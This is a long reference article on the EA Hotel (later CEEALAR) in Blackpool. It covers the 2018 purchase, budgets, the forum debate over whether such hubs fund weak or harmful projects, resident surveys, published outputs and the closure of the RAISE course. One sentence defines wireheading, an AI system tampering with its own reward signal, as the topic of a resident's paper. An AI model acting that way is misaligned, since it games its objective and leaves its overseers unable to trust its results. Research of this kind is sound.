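# Low-cost residential hubs for independent effective altruism and AI safety researchers

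## Why fund a place to live instead of a salary

A low-cost residential hub is a house or small hotel where people who have a project but no employer can live, eat and work for little or no money, because donors cover most of the bill. The main example is a former seaside hotel in Blackpool, in north-west England. It opened in 2018 as the EA Hotel and in 2020 became a registered charity, the Centre for Enabling EA Learning and Research (CEEALAR). It was still hosting people in 2026, when the team behind an online directory of AI safety resources chose it for *AISafety.com hackathon 2026*, a four-day event in September. Its residents are the people who live there to work on a project, whom the hotel's documents also call guests or grantees.

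Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and carry out the ways of helping others that do the most good per unit of money or time. Greg Colbourn, who bought the hotel, described it to The Times as "working out how to do the most good and then doing it". The movement took shape about fifteen years ago and has no leader, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). The philosopher Peter Singer puts its size at tens of thousands of people in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026). Its standard example of a good donation is one to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes insecticide-treated bed nets in sub-Saharan Africa.

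AI safety, the research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, has become the movement's most prominent cause. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed with that description in the eNCA report but added that, across the whole movement, global health had received much more money for many years. Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts the 2025 grants of the movement's dominant grantmaker, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), at roughly $840 million. Nearly $490 million of that went to long-term and existential risk, overwhelmingly AI safety, and about $150 million to global health and development. AI safety now has money, but newcomers without an institution behind them have difficulty getting any of it.

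An independent researcher works on a question of their own choosing without an employer or a university post. In an essay carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2018), the blogger Scott Alexander contrasted the research of well-funded institutions with "individual labors of love", which people finance themselves or with help from a few small donors. He thought the people behind these smaller efforts were the ones exploring the less likely scenarios and the weirder assumptions.

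In early 2019, an EA Hotel funding appeal described three typical residents, none of them a researcher in the strict sense. One is starting a charity and comes for six months instead of fitting the work around a day job. Another runs events and retreats for the community without pay. The third spends a few months reading, decides which causes matter most, and leaves with an operations job at an EA organisation. By 2026, CEEALAR had narrowed its criteria, reserving subsidised places for people working to reduce existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), though it still required no credentials.

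### The newcomer's problem

Grantmakers prefer applicants with a track record. Building one takes months of unpaid work, and most people have to spend those months earning rent.

The newcomer lacks legibility, which is how easily a funder can judge a person or project from credentials and track record. A self-taught programmer with a notebook full of ideas is less legible than a doctoral student with two published papers and a well-known supervisor, even if the programmer's ideas are better. In a fundraising appeal for roof repairs, CEEALAR (2025) called it sensible for funders to select for legibility but argued that they lose good people that way. Its examples were founders whose projects are too new for a cautious institution, career changers with talent but few EA credentials, and researchers whose ideas fit no existing category.

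The number of such people is disputed. *EA is vetting-constrained*, a March 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes the problem to a shortage of staff who can check applications. Its evidence is anecdotal. One new organisation reached the interview stage but was rejected, and learned that the grantmaker lacked the expertise to assess its plan and so had relied on the quality of its references. Another approached at least four grantmakers. Three deferred to the fourth, which promised a decision in November, then in December, then after the holidays, and had still not replied. The post also offers another explanation, that grantmakers set a high bar and newcomers miss it, and suggests that both factors contribute.

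A manager of the EA Meta Fund, which pays for projects that build up the movement, disagreed in the comments. The fund had received fewer applications than it expected and had time to vet more. It financed about a quarter of them. About half fell clearly short, and the rest looked borderline, which closer study confirmed. The manager thought the real shortage was of mentoring and active outreach, and reported a year later that the fund still received only about a dozen applications each round.

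That reply is better evidence than the anecdotes, though it covers only one fund in one area. It also doesn't explain why so few people applied. CEEALAR says many never apply because they expect a refusal, but the fund couldn't distinguish this from a shortage of good projects.

### What a hub provides

The most obvious benefit is a low cost of living, which lengthens a person's runway, the number of months a person or organisation can keep going on the money they have. Savings of £6,000 last four months at £1,500 a month, but a year at £500 a month, which is about what the EA Hotel reported spending on each resident in early 2019. By September 2025 the cost had risen, but CEEALAR could still host someone for under £1,100 a month, including food, cleaning, management, bills and a modest stipend. CEEALAR says its costs are roughly half those of London or San Francisco, so a donor's money supports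 someone there for about twice as long.

Alexander suggested that the established charities put up with San Francisco prices because being there gave them access to funders and other resources. The EA Hotel acknowledged that London and the Bay Area had such advantages, but argued that the cost of living there forced many people into low-risk, short-term plans. A cheap seaside town therefore suits work that a person can do at a desk anywhere, but is much less suitable for a project whose next step is to meet investors or join a laboratory.

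A hub needs its own runway, because residents lose their homes as well as their funding if it closes. The EA Hotel gave 18 months as the "industry standard", but the hotel has often had far less. CEEALAR (2024) told its supporters that the hotel's runway was down to four months in November 2023 and back to about a year and a half by July 2024, after a fundraising campaign.

Living in a hub also saves time on housework. Under Colbourn's original plan, a live-in manager would do the shopping, cooking, cleaning and laundry, leaving residents the whole day for their projects. Cooking for twenty people in one kitchen takes far fewer hours than twenty people each making dinner. The hub now offers less of this help. Under the 2026 terms, residents take turns cooking the shared vegan dinner and serve themselves at breakfast and lunch. With 15 to 20 people in the house, each resident still cooks dinner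 much less often than someone living alone.

A hub also gives residents company. The charity founder in the 2019 sketch gets advice from people who have already started charities, and changes the project's scope as a result. These conversations can also happen at conferences, but conferences come a few times a year and retreats last a week at most. CEEALAR argues that collaborations and career changes need more time and continuity than either allows.

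Living together also helps with the legibility problem, because staff see how residents think, work with others and respond to setbacks. A first stay lasts up to six weeks, and an extension depends partly on progress. The hotel can therefore admit someone on little evidence and decide later whether to extend their stay, whereas a grantmaker has to decide from an application form. But the staff who judge residents are also their hosts, so they may find it harder to say no than a distant grantmaker would.

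### Grants, offices, fellowships and shared houses

Several more familiar arrangements overlap with a hub. They differ mainly in what they pay for and in how much freedom they leave.

| Arrangement | What the person gets | Who chooses the work | Usual length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash grant | Money to live and work anywhere | The applicant, in a proposal the funder approves | The term of the grant |
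| Coworking office | A desk and daytime company | The user | As long as the user or a sponsor pays |
| Fixed-term fellowship | Mentors, a cohort, often a stipend | Largely the programme | Weeks or months, with a set end |
| Ordinary shared house | A room and housemates | Each housemate, often in an unrelated job | As long as the tenant pays rent |
| Residential hub | A room, food, workspace and peers, sometimes a stipend | The resident | In Blackpool in 2026, six weeks at first and twelve months at most |

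A cash grant is the strongest alternative to funding a room. Cash is flexible, and it can help people whom a room in Blackpool cannot, such as a parent with children at school or a researcher who needs a laboratory. The case for the room rests partly on bulk buying and partly on company, which cash does not provide. Funding a room is also a smaller decision for the donor. CEEALAR tells applicants to expect to spend 30 to 60 minutes on the form and usually to get an answer within two weeks, and a stay that goes badly can end after six weeks.

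An office solves a narrower problem than a residential hub because it doesn't lower researchers' rent and it closes in the evening. A shared house is available in the evening and can be as cheap as a hub, but somebody has to find the building, choose the housemates and organise the cooking. According to the EA Hotel, there were various initiatives before 2017 to move together to somewhere very cheap, but none went ahead.

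Fellowships are the closest alternative to hubs in purpose, and they have attracted much more money. The best-known in AI safety is MATS, which pairs early-career researchers with experienced mentors. In the comments under CEEALAR's 2025 appeal, one supporter welcomed imitations of MATS because MATS itself had become so hard to get into. Another replied that the field already had plenty of fellowships and lacked a place where people "can work without constantly performing for funders". CEEALAR's managers saw merit in both views. They wrote that housing for self-directed people is "vague and hard to evaluate", whereas a programme of three to six months gives a funder something to measure. A hub is hard to evaluate because it takes in people whom funders find hard to judge.

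### Paying for work that will mostly fail

Many residents will produce little of lasting importance, and the hotel's supporters have never claimed otherwise. They argue from expected value, which is the average of all possible outcomes weighted by probability. In a 2016 example from Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a $1 million grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths has the same expected value as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing.

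Hits-based giving applies this to a whole set of grants. The donor funds many projects that will probably fail, hoping that a few large successes will make up for the rest, much as a venture capital firm does with start-ups. Karnofsky's examples include the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which helped bring about the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early work on the contraceptive pill. Karnofsky acknowledged that survivorship bias might make such a list look more impressive than it should, because few people remember the projects that failed.

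The hotel applies the same reasoning to admissions. For stays of more than 30 days, a CEEALAR committee scores each proposal against the good that the cost of the stay would do at GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty. If there is space, the proposal's expected good has to match that amount, and the bar rises as rooms fill up. At £1,100 a month, a six-month stay costs £6,600. If only one such stay in twenty leads to something useful, that one has to do as much good as £132,000 given to GiveDirectly; if only one in a hundred does, the figure is £660,000. Nobody can measure these odds in advance, so two careful assessors can reach opposite verdicts on the same applicant. Residents pledge to work towards doing the most good they can, but they don't owe any particular output.

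The calculation also needs to account for what would have happened without the hotel (the counterfactual). If a resident would have written the same paper in a parent's spare room, the hotel has saved someone rent but produced no additional paper. Nuño Sempere, a 19-year-old resident from Madrid, told The Times that he could never have continued his work without the hotel. If so, nearly all of that work is due to the hotel, though residents can only guess what they would have done otherwise.

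Choosing people who have no other way to do the work increases the hotel's counterfactual effect, but it also carries a risk that Karnofsky pointed out in the same essay. A funder who backs exciting projects that nobody else supports, without understanding them deeply, will drift towards those that others turned down for good reasons. Open Philanthropy's remedy was to rely on experts in each field, but a small charity that takes applicants from many fields can hardly do the same. Much of the later argument over the hotel's value for money is about whether other funders pass over its residents because they lack paperwork or because they show little promise.

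Jacob Davis argues in Jacobin that effective altruism has drifted from its founding principles into building "a playground and safety net" for a small and privileged group. Free board for members of the movement easily invites that criticism, which would apply even if the hotel selected its residents well. The hotel's best defence is its admissions rule, which at least compares each stay with giving the money to people in poverty. However, its own trustees, staff and advisers supply the estimates for that comparison.

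### Where the evidence comes from

Most of the available information about the hotel comes from the hotel itself. Its managers have published budgets, fundraising appeals and survey results, usually when they needed money, and much of the data on residents comes from the hotel's own surveys. Outsiders have written little. When an editor last revised the forum's reference entry, *Centre for Enabling EA Learning & Research*, in July 2022, its reading list had only two outside pieces, Alexander's essay and The Economist's *Daytrippers and utilitarians* (2018), both from the hotel's first months.

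The main check on the hotel's account is public argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, where critics have questioned its figures and its managers have responded. But the forum's community is close-knit, and one commenter who praised the 2025 appeal disclosed a friendship with the new director. Outside press coverage is not always more reliable. The Times reported that Colbourn paid £100,000 for the building, while Colbourn's own announcement gave the price as £130,000.

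## 2018: a hotel bought for £130,000

Greg Colbourn bought the Athena Hotel, a 17-bedroom building two minutes' walk from Blackpool beach, for £130,000. On 4 June 2018, three weeks after taking it over, he published *EA Hotel with free accommodation and board for two years* on the Effective Altruism Forum. He invited members of the movement to live there at his expense while they worked on whatever they thought would do the most good.

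The Times described Colbourn as a 37-year-old former 3D-printing entrepreneur who had sold his holdings of the cryptocurrency ether after its price jumped in 2017. By his own account, he would have got twice as much three weeks later. He planned to give the hotel to a new charity, which would also save him the tax on his gains. In the meantime he was the hotel's owner, only funder and acting manager. He had set aside money for the first year, and expected to cover the next few as well if the cryptocurrency markets kept at least a third of their value. By January 2019 prices had fallen further than he expected, and he was asking others for donations.

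The hotel had 17 bedrooms. The sellers had advertised 18, but the room numbers skipped 13. Twelve bedrooms had their own shower. Downstairs, a bar for 40 people, a dining room for 32 and a small lounge provided enough space for a workshop or small conference. Old subsidence had left the stairs and some of the floors leaning by about five degrees, which Colbourn said felt at first like being on a ship. He also thought the cellars would make a passable nuclear shelter, and suggested that outsiders might pay £1 a day to reserve a place. He dropped the reservation idea after a commenter pointed out that "first come, first served" would be simpler.

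### Why a hotel cost so little

*EA Hotel Fundraiser 1*, the funding appeal with the three typical residents, also explains Blackpool's prices. The town was still a popular resort in the 1980s, but it fell out of fashion when foreign holidays became cheaper. To protect the town's main industry, the council refused many owners permission to turn their hotels into homes. This left thousands of hotel rooms that few people wanted to stay in, and that could not legally be used as housing.

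The council had relaxed its position by the time Colbourn bought. According to Blackpool Council's *Holiday accommodation*, its planning strategy lets more hotels become homes than before, so that the number of holiday beds can fall to a level the town can support. Restrictions still apply in the strongest clusters of hotels, which the council mapped in 2017. Zoning rules required Colbourn to keep the Athena nominally open to the public. He planned to charge outsiders high prices and leave the "No Vacancies" signs in the windows. A buyer who can't convert a hotel into flats will pay only for what it can earn as a hotel, which in Blackpool was very little. Colbourn wanted a hotel anyway, so the restriction lowered his price without interfering with his plans.

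Most of the saving came from property. One reader commenting on Scott Alexander's essay about the hotel, *Practically-A-Book Review*, posted figures from a price-comparison website in which rents in Blackpool were 71% below London's but groceries only 16% below. Another used similar figures to show that Bucharest was about 38% cheaper than Blackpool. Colbourn knew he could find equally low costs abroad, particularly in South-East Asia. He chose Blackpool because it was in a rich, English-speaking country with stable institutions, and because he had strong personal ties to Britain. Manchester, where he had been living, cost about twice as much. He and his housemates had moved there for its city life but rarely left the house, so he reckoned they "might as well have been in Blackpool".

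### The original terms

A resident would get a room with a desk, vegan meals, cleaning, laundry and £30 a week for everything else. Colbourn estimated that not having to shop, cook or clean would give each person one to two extra hours a day. The stipend was £25 when he published the post, but he raised it to £30 on 7 June after a commenter listed regular expenses missing from his budget, including tampons, prescriptions, contact lenses and haircuts. The budget already allowed for a phone, a laptop and one £200 flight home a year. Another commenter thought £25 unrealistic for a middle-class Briton but acceptable, because people could freelance or draw on savings. The scheme, however, was meant to help people who had no savings.

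In return, residents only had to pledge to do the most good they could. Colbourn's informal standard was that a resident should do more good in a year than a £5,700 donation to the most effective charity, plus whatever good they would otherwise have done, perhaps by donating a couple of thousand pounds a year from an ordinary salary. But no one had to show that they had met this standard. Colbourn liked the arrangement's "slightly anarchic feel" and thought people tired of chasing grants would like it too.

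He proposed light safeguards. Short stays would need only the manager's approval. Stays of over a month would need the agreement of four of the five trustees, with the manager and a residents' representative among the four. Applicants would need some history in the movement and references from people in good standing. He suggested a three-month probation and a one-page quarterly progress report as possibilities, and preferred voluntary meetings with a work coordinator to compulsory ones. The firmest rule was the two-year limit, which he thought would allow time for serious work while discouraging dependence, but even this could be extended for someone close to finishing a major project.

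Colbourn acknowledged that waiving detailed applications was fair only if demand stayed low. He expected it would, because the hotel was in Blackpool rather than London or the Bay Area. If many more people applied than the hotel could house, he would have to reconsider.

### Working through the budget

The purchase price comes to about £7,650 a room. A landlord who wanted a 7% return on £130,000 would need £9,100 a year, which is £535 a room, or about £45 a month. Colbourn used this figure to show how little the building added to the cost of living there. He left the purchase price out of his running costs because he expected the hotel to keep its value.

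Those running costs were £5,700 per person per year, or £91,200 in total, with 16 residents in single rooms and the manager in the seventeenth. Elsewhere in the same post, Colbourn gave an annual budget of £87,000, or about £5,400 each. The £5 increase in the weekly stipend explains almost all of the difference, since it adds £4,160 a year for 16 people. He evidently updated the headline figure and left the older ones further down.

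Staff made up about £30,000 of the £87,000, a little over a third, or about £1,875 per resident. Each resident's stipend comes to £1,560 a year, and food, at £2.75 a day, to about £1,000. That leaves only about £1,250 per resident for heating, repairs, insurance, cleaning supplies and the other costs of running an old seaside building.

Much of the spending is fixed, so the cost per person depends heavily on how full the hotel is. Colbourn gave figures for 16 residents and for 35, the number the existing beds could hold if most people shared. He also estimated that six months at half occupancy or less would cost just under £33,000.

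| Residents | Cost per person per year | Total per year |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | About £8,250 | About £66,000 |
| 16 | £5,700 | £91,200 |
| 35 | About £4,000 | About £140,000 |

The bottom row looks optimistic. Going from 16 residents to 35 adds about £49,000 to the estimate, or roughly £2,570 per extra person. Food and stipend alone take up about £2,560 of that, leaving almost nothing for additional hot water, laundry and staff time.

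One commenter thought the budget also understated the cost of the manager. Colbourn was offering £20,000 a year plus room and board, but someone good enough for the job might earn far more elsewhere and give away $75,000 to $150,000 a year. With the hotel 80% full, those lost donations would come to about $6,000 to $12,000 per resident, which the commenter put in the same range as paying people's rent in London or the Bay Area. This assumes that the manager could get such a high-paying job and would donate most of the income, so the hidden cost would be close to zero for an ordinary hotel manager from Blackpool.

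Paying guests could cover part of the bill. Colbourn put the cost of housing and feeding one person at £330 a month, excluding the stipend. If eight of the 16 guests paid double that, £660, plus £130 to cover one stipend, they would bring in £6,320 a month. This would exactly cover the £5,280 spent on housing and feeding all 16 and the £1,040 in stipends for the eight who stay free, so donors would pay nothing for the eight free places or the manager's place.

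Colbourn gave this monthly charge as £825 in one sentence and £780 in the next. Working back from £5,700 a year gives £820, so £825 is probably the safer figure. Either is cheap for full board, at about £26 or £27 a night, compared with £15 to £60 without food at local hotels. The harder part would be finding eight people who wanted to live in a Blackpool hotel all year. Colbourn expected gaps between bookings, and thought a lower markup of 50% on half the rooms would realistically cut the cost of the free places by 10 to 35%. He also didn't really want paying guests, since each one took a room from someone who could be working. He planned to give them priority only if the hotel's finances required it, for instance if its reserves fell below 12 months.

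Colbourn used the same budget to explain why he wasn't simply giving people money. A frugal person in London might manage on £15,000 a year, so his £5,700 would last them a little over a third of a year. They would also have to shop, cook and clean. He concluded that a Londoner would need to be about four times as productive as the average hotel resident to be as good a use of his money. His figures support a multiple nearer three. Living in London costs 2.6 times as much, and one or two extra hours on top of an eight-hour day raise the multiple to between 3 and 3.3. He counted the benefits of company separately.

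The comparison is with living in London, though, not with cash grants in general. Colbourn accepted that someone living just as cheaply in South-East Asia would be an equally good investment, and that to be consistent he should offer grants to such people too. But checking their spending would be difficult. A £5,000 grant covers only half a year for someone who spends £10,000 a year, and asking for bank statements would be intrusive. In a hotel, the funder knows each person's living costs because the hotel pays them.

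### What Colbourn thought could go wrong

Colbourn had put off work for most of his own doctorate, so he took idleness seriously as a risk. He worried that unproductive residents might hide in their rooms, or become the most sociable people in the house and distract everyone. But he had mixed feelings about policing idleness, because while avoiding his thesis he had read the early writing that led to effective altruism and looked into 3D printing, which later became his business. He was also encouraged by the AI Safety Camp in Gran Canaria, a ten-day research event where the participants, some of them likely future residents, had worked very hard. However, they had to present their results on the last day, and hotel residents would have no such deadline.

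He thought a house full of people with the same beliefs could become insular and then "cult-like". He hoped that a steady flow of visitors, including a few from outside the movement, would prevent this. He also thought residents might be more prone than most people to mental illness, partly because the hotel would attract people who were short of money or socially isolated. To help them, he proposed a supportive community and perhaps a counsellor, though he had not budgeted for one.

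Visas were a more practical obstacle, because many of those interested came from abroad and Britain was about to leave the European Union. A charity could sponsor volunteers for up to 12 months, half the stay the hotel was offering, but the hotel first had to become a charity and then apply for permission to sponsor them.

Colbourn also needed enough people to come. Just over 30 had expressed interest by the time of the post, and he wanted another three to five times as many, since people often say they'll move and then don't. Some weeks later *Practically-A-Book Review* put the number of interested people at 115, with three residents already in the house. A poll showed that most people wanted to stay for one to three months, but Colbourn thought the hotel would achieve most with stays of one to two years. He reasoned that people who needed only a few weeks would probably have found a way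 to do the same work elsewhere.

Commenters worried most about the manager, who would have to handle the accounts, the kitchen, the cleaning, the safety certificates and the residents' morale. One pointed out that the £20,000 salary was little more than half what similar jobs paid in the private sector, for hard work in a depressed seaside town. Another had run a weekend retreat for 25 people, found the housing, cooking and cleaning very difficult, and doubted that many people in the movement could do better. Several suggested hiring an experienced hotel manager from outside the movement. Colbourn wanted someone who shared the project's aims, but agreed to consider splitting the job in two and planned a six-month trial in case he chose badly.

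Colbourn expected to lose about £50,000 if the project failed. Selling the hotel for 15% less than he had paid would cost him about £20,000, and running it half-empty for six months would cost just under £33,000. He would also lose about 250 hours of his own time. He compared the loss to a bad cryptocurrency trade, and he had made more than one of about that size. He thought the possible gains were so much larger than the loss that the project was worth attempting even with a 50% chance of failure. He conceded that £50,000 could pay for a lot of other good work, and offered to fund anyone who would build a proper model of the project's value.

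That estimate includes only money and time. It assumes that residents who fail will have achieved nothing, and so leaves out the possibility that some do harm.

### An objection about who would come

A commenter with the username vollmer posted the first serious criticism on 6 June, and its central concern was harm. The commenter praised Colbourn's commitment but argued that most people doing valuable work couldn't use the hotel. Students had to be near their universities. Anyone starting a really promising project would very likely find a donor, who should be glad to pay for them to live in Oxford, London or the Bay Area, where the useful contacts were. That would leave Blackpool with people whose work the movement's donors had decided not to fund. The commenter called the chance of harm "non-trivial" unless highly experienced people helped to run the hotel.

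In the second half of the argument, about what these people might do, vollmer wrote that the first bad project in a field can do more damage than an additional good one can make up for. For example, a clumsy public protest for AI regulation might discredit the idea before a careful policy group could promote it. If so, funders are right to be cautious about small and cheap projects too, because a project's price is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. vollmer's conclusion was that the hotel might not be worth the risk, though the comment included no prediction of how it would turn out.

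John Maxwell, who was about to become the hotel's first long-term resident, replied that good projects could not count on finding a donor. EA Grants, a programme run by the Centre for Effective Altruism, had turned down 95% of its applicants, accepting 33 applications out of 722. In response, vollmer guessed that perhaps half of the applications came from people who hardly knew the movement, and argued that the obvious remedy was to fund more of the rejected projects directly. Maxwell doubted that the Centre could reliably pick the best 33 from such a list. The rejection rate undermines the claim that any great project will find money, but it is much weaker evidence of how good the 689 rejected applications were.

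Colbourn accepted that the average quality of work at the hotel might be lower than elsewhere, but thought it could still do as much good per pound as the rest of the movement. To vollmer this was the wrong measure, because the movement was then shorter of capable people than of money. On this view, spending $25,000 to do $100,000 worth of good was better than spending $4,000 to do $50,000 worth, even though the second was about three times as efficient. Whether the hotel was good value therefore depended partly on whether its residents were giving up more valuable work in a big city, which people stuck in unrelated jobs to pay the rent were not.

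They also disagreed about how common harmful projects were. Colbourn could think of only one in the movement, and it didn't seem to have done lasting damage. In reply, vollmer said that some of the Effective Altruism Foundation's projects had probably done more harm than good too, and thought there were likely others. As a compromise, another commenter proposed that the hotel ban political and publicity work, where mistakes are hard to undo, but admit research, where the most likely failure is wasted time. Most of the expected residents would have qualified, and vollmer agreed that research was safer, though published findings could sometimes be dangerous too.

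One commenter also warned that junior researchers without a supervisor tend to choose poor questions, miss existing work and write papers that nobody reads. Colbourn suggested remote supervision and help from other residents, and thought people could do some work alone, such as literature reviews. These hopes were reasonable, but the hotel had not arranged any supervisors.

On 26 June, a commenter gave the fullest answer to vollmer, describing the hotel as a stepping stone. The commenter argued that people without savings can't take a few months off to earn the trust of potential funders, prepare for a career change, write a decent grant proposal or recover from burnout. The hotel would give them that time, and the two-year limit would stop it from becoming a way of life. On this view, funders' lack of interest is weak evidence about a resident, who may never have asked them for anything.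 Maxwell, for example, moved in to teach himself machine learning without ever having applied for money elsewhere, and he doubted that any funder would have paid for it.

This reply is a good answer to the claim that the hotel would fill up with rejected applicants, but a weaker one to the concern about harm. Its author admitted to being biased in the hotel's favour and to having no idea how many unfunded projects deserved to stay unfunded.

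Treating the hotel as a stepping stone also creates a problem that a reader of *Practically-A-Book Review* had seen in a communal house of about the same size. The best people there soon left for something better, while the weaker ones stayed as long as they could. A strict limit on stays would help, but the reader expected the hotel to bend its own rules, as such places usually do, "for very human reasons".

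## 2018 to early 2020: the first residents and what they produced

About a quarter of the residents surveyed in January 2019 fitted vollmer's prediction that the hotel would attract people whose work donors had decided not to fund. Toon Alfrink, a resident who also managed the hotel part-time, surveyed 19 of the 20 people there, and Colbourn (2019) published the results in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 2*. Five had applied unsuccessfully for jobs or grants at EA organisations, four had never applied, three had held such a job or grant in the past, and seven worked for an EA organisation at the time and paid some or all of their costs.

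One forum commenter had a different worry about the seven with jobs, and thought that charities should pay a living wage instead of letting the hotel cover their employees' rent. Peter Hurford of Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with several staff in Blackpool, replied that it paid these staff more than enough for rent and that they paid the hotel cost price.

On average, residents had 4.6 years of university education and 4.8 years of work experience, counting only work that had advanced their careers or done some good. Philosophy was the most common subject of study. Ten had worked in research, eight had started or managed something, and five had developed software. Fifteen had been to EA Global, effective altruism's main conference, so most were not new to the movement. The less typical residents included a counselling psychologist with a doctorate in human-animal interaction,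 and a man who had quit his job in London to learn programming and write a video game for charity.

Thirteen of the 19 named AI safety or the far future among their interests, against four for animal welfare and three for global poverty. *EA Hotel Fundraiser 7* (CEEALAR, 2019) later gave a better measure, the share of person-days (one person staying for one day). People working on AI safety and existential risk accounted for about 45% of the roughly 7,600 person-days up to the end of October 2019, or about nine years of one person's time.

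Fifteen of the 19 said they would be doing the same work without the hotel, but less of it. Seven of the fifteen were doing independent research, five were starting charities, two were studying and one worked in operations. Of the other four, two would have taken ordinary jobs, one would have gone into the civil service and one would have studied AI safety. Research and study overlapped. In the short biographies that Colbourn published with the survey, at least six current or former residents were teaching themselves something, usually alongside a project.

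### Counting the output

The hotel published its first list of results in March 2019, in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 4*, and extended it to the end of October in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 6*. Both lists are cumulative. Karma is a post's score from readers' votes on the Effective Altruism Forum or on LessWrong, a related forum about rationality and AI.

| | First 10 months | First 17 months |
|---|---|---|
| Person-days | About 4,000 | About 7,600 |
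| Cost of hosting residents | About £66,500 | About £110,400 |
| Part of that paid by residents | About £7,600 | About £17,900 |
| Forum posts | 29 | 46 |
| Total karma | About 1,000 | About 1,500 |
| Papers published | None counted | 2 |
| Online courses followed | 12 courses | 18 modules |
| Online courses produced | 1 course | 2.5 modules |
| AI safety events | None counted | 3 |
| Rationality workshops | None counted | 1 |
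| Retreats hosted | 4 | 2 |
| Retreats organised | 2 | 2 |
| Internships at EA organisations | 2 | 2 |
| Jobs at EA organisations | 1 | 2 |
| Projects "incubated" | 3 | 3 |

The reported number of retreats hosted fell, probably because the hotel first counted three consecutive London events separately and later counted them as one. A year later, CEEALAR (2020) disclosed in *CEEALAR Fundraiser 9* that one of the three incubated projects was the hotel itself.

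The hotel gave no cost per item, and its totals don't produce a useful one. Dividing £110,400 by 46 posts gives £2,400 a post, but that treats the papers, events and jobs as worthless. Residents' time cost about £14.50 per person-day, excluding the purchase of the building. The hotel's managers warned against judging it by output per pound, joking that sending someone to prison would be even better by that standard because it's free. They suggested output per person-day instead and asked readers whether it seemed high compared with an average member of the movement, but gave no figure for the average member.

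By that measure, residents published one post for every 165 person-days, or about five and a half months of one person's time. The rate fell from one every 138 person-days in the first ten months to about one every 210 in the next seven, although residents also ran more events then. This would be slow for a house of full-time writers, but the managers said that some residents spent months on unpublished work and others spent most of their time on reading, research conversations or self-therapy.

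The finished work included two papers. Davide Zagami, a computer engineering graduate from Italy, co-wrote a workshop paper on wireheading and presented a poster on it at a major AI conference. Wireheading is when an AI system tampers with its own reward signal instead of doing its task. *Effect heterogeneity and external validity* (Huitfeldt, 2019), published in the *European Journal of Epidemiology*, was about applying the results of medical studies to different populations. In it, Huitfeldt credited a three-month stay at the hotel with very significant improvements. But a preprint had been available since 2016, so the hotel helped to finish a paper that was already well advanced.

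Employers deserve some of the credit too. Saulius Šimčikas won a forum prize for a post on whether companies would keep their animal welfare promises, but a colleague pointed out that he had written it while working for Rethink Charity. Alfrink wrote another well-received post on the first list, the March 2019 essay arguing that the movement was short of people to vet applications. Alfrink was helping to manage a hotel that needed funding, and had just as much trouble raising money for a course project.

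Much of the rest was self-study. John Maxwell took nine of the first 12 courses. Samuel Knoche, who was learning machine learning by rebuilding well-known systems, produced most of the software on the second list. Kris Gulati, who was preparing for a doctorate in economics, earned distinctions in two Open University mathematics modules. His entry also listed completing the first week of a politics course. Some other entries were closer to plans. One resident had the idea for a book, another had submitted an essay and was waiting for the reviewers, and a third had drawn up a recruitment plan and publicised a job advert.

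Karma doesn't show which posts were important. Max Carpendale, who had come to Blackpool to study whether invertebrates can suffer, got 60 points for a post on treating repetitive strain injury. That was the second-highest score among the new posts from April to October 2019, and higher than any AI safety post from that period.

For many entries, the resident also estimated the chance that the same thing would have happened without the hotel. Zagami put it at 15% for the wireheading paper, and Magnus Vinding put it at 99% for a long critique of the movement's focus on AI. The hotel concluded from these estimates that it was responsible for more than half of the value of the work. But the estimates cover only whether a particular post or paper would exist, and the resident might have done something just as good instead. The managers acknowledged this in *EA Hotel Fundraiser 6* and promised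 to ask about it next. Residents also had reason to give the hotel generous credit, because it required anyone on a longer stay to keep reporting how much difference it was making.

One reader asked how long each person had stayed, since some seemed to have produced very little for ten months. The hotel refused to say, arguing that residents would then choose projects that looked good from outside, a pressure it aimed to protect them from. But without this information, readers couldn't tell whether a resident's work had taken a month or a year. The hotel also had no comparison group, such as people who had applied at the same time but never moved in. The lists are therefore good evidence that some residents did real work, but weak evidence that they did more than they would have elsewhere.

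In November 2019 the hotel published accounts of 14 residents and one organisation, including what each would probably have done without the hotel. It chose them for a fundraising appeal when it had just over three months of money left, so they are unlikely to be typical. But it is possible to trace what several of these people did for years afterwards.

### RAISE, a course that closed

RAISE, short for Road to AI Safety Excellence, was Alfrink's attempt to create an online course for people who wanted to do AI safety research. By his own account in Alfrink (2019), *RAISE post-mortem*, he started it as a Dutch bachelor's student with 10 to 15 free hours a week, no committed co-founder and little technical knowledge. More than 80 people volunteered to write material, but few did so consistently. He then began paying people, but could afford only about one full-time worker at a low wage, and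 never had more than two months of funding.

About a year in, the RAISE team moved to the hotel. Free board let it grow from the equivalent of 1.5 full-time people to 4.3, and the hotel reported that the team's output quadrupled. When funding ran out in November 2018, RAISE carried on at nearly full strength until an experimental grant arrived three weeks later.

The team tested the course in April 2019 and found no benefit. In *Our plan for 2019-2020*, RAISE (2019) blamed the test, which had few participants, produced widely varying results and did not measure what participants already knew. The funder had allowed only a month for the test. The team also had little idea how much people were using the course. An AI safety research organisation then declined to continue its support, and the Long-Term Future Fund, one of the movement's main sources of grants for AI safety, turned down an application.

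A conversation with one of the fund's grantmakers persuaded the team to stop teaching and instead advise students, funders and research organisations on how to train new researchers. The grantmaker publicly objected that this was almost the opposite of their advice. In the grantmaker's view, RAISE's main fault had been telling people what to learn before it understood the problem itself, and the new plan would make that worse. RAISE closed in June, and Alfrink took a job as a software developer at a Dutch public-sector bank.

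Outsiders had doubted the project from early on. In an online discussion, *Why were people skeptical about RAISE*, one commenter recalled that the team seemed to have no experience in the research it was trying to teach, and so picked obvious topics over useful ones. Another thought the most valuable researchers would be those who asked new questions, which is hard to teach. If the first criticism was right, the hotel had given RAISE more staff and time but not the expertise it needed.

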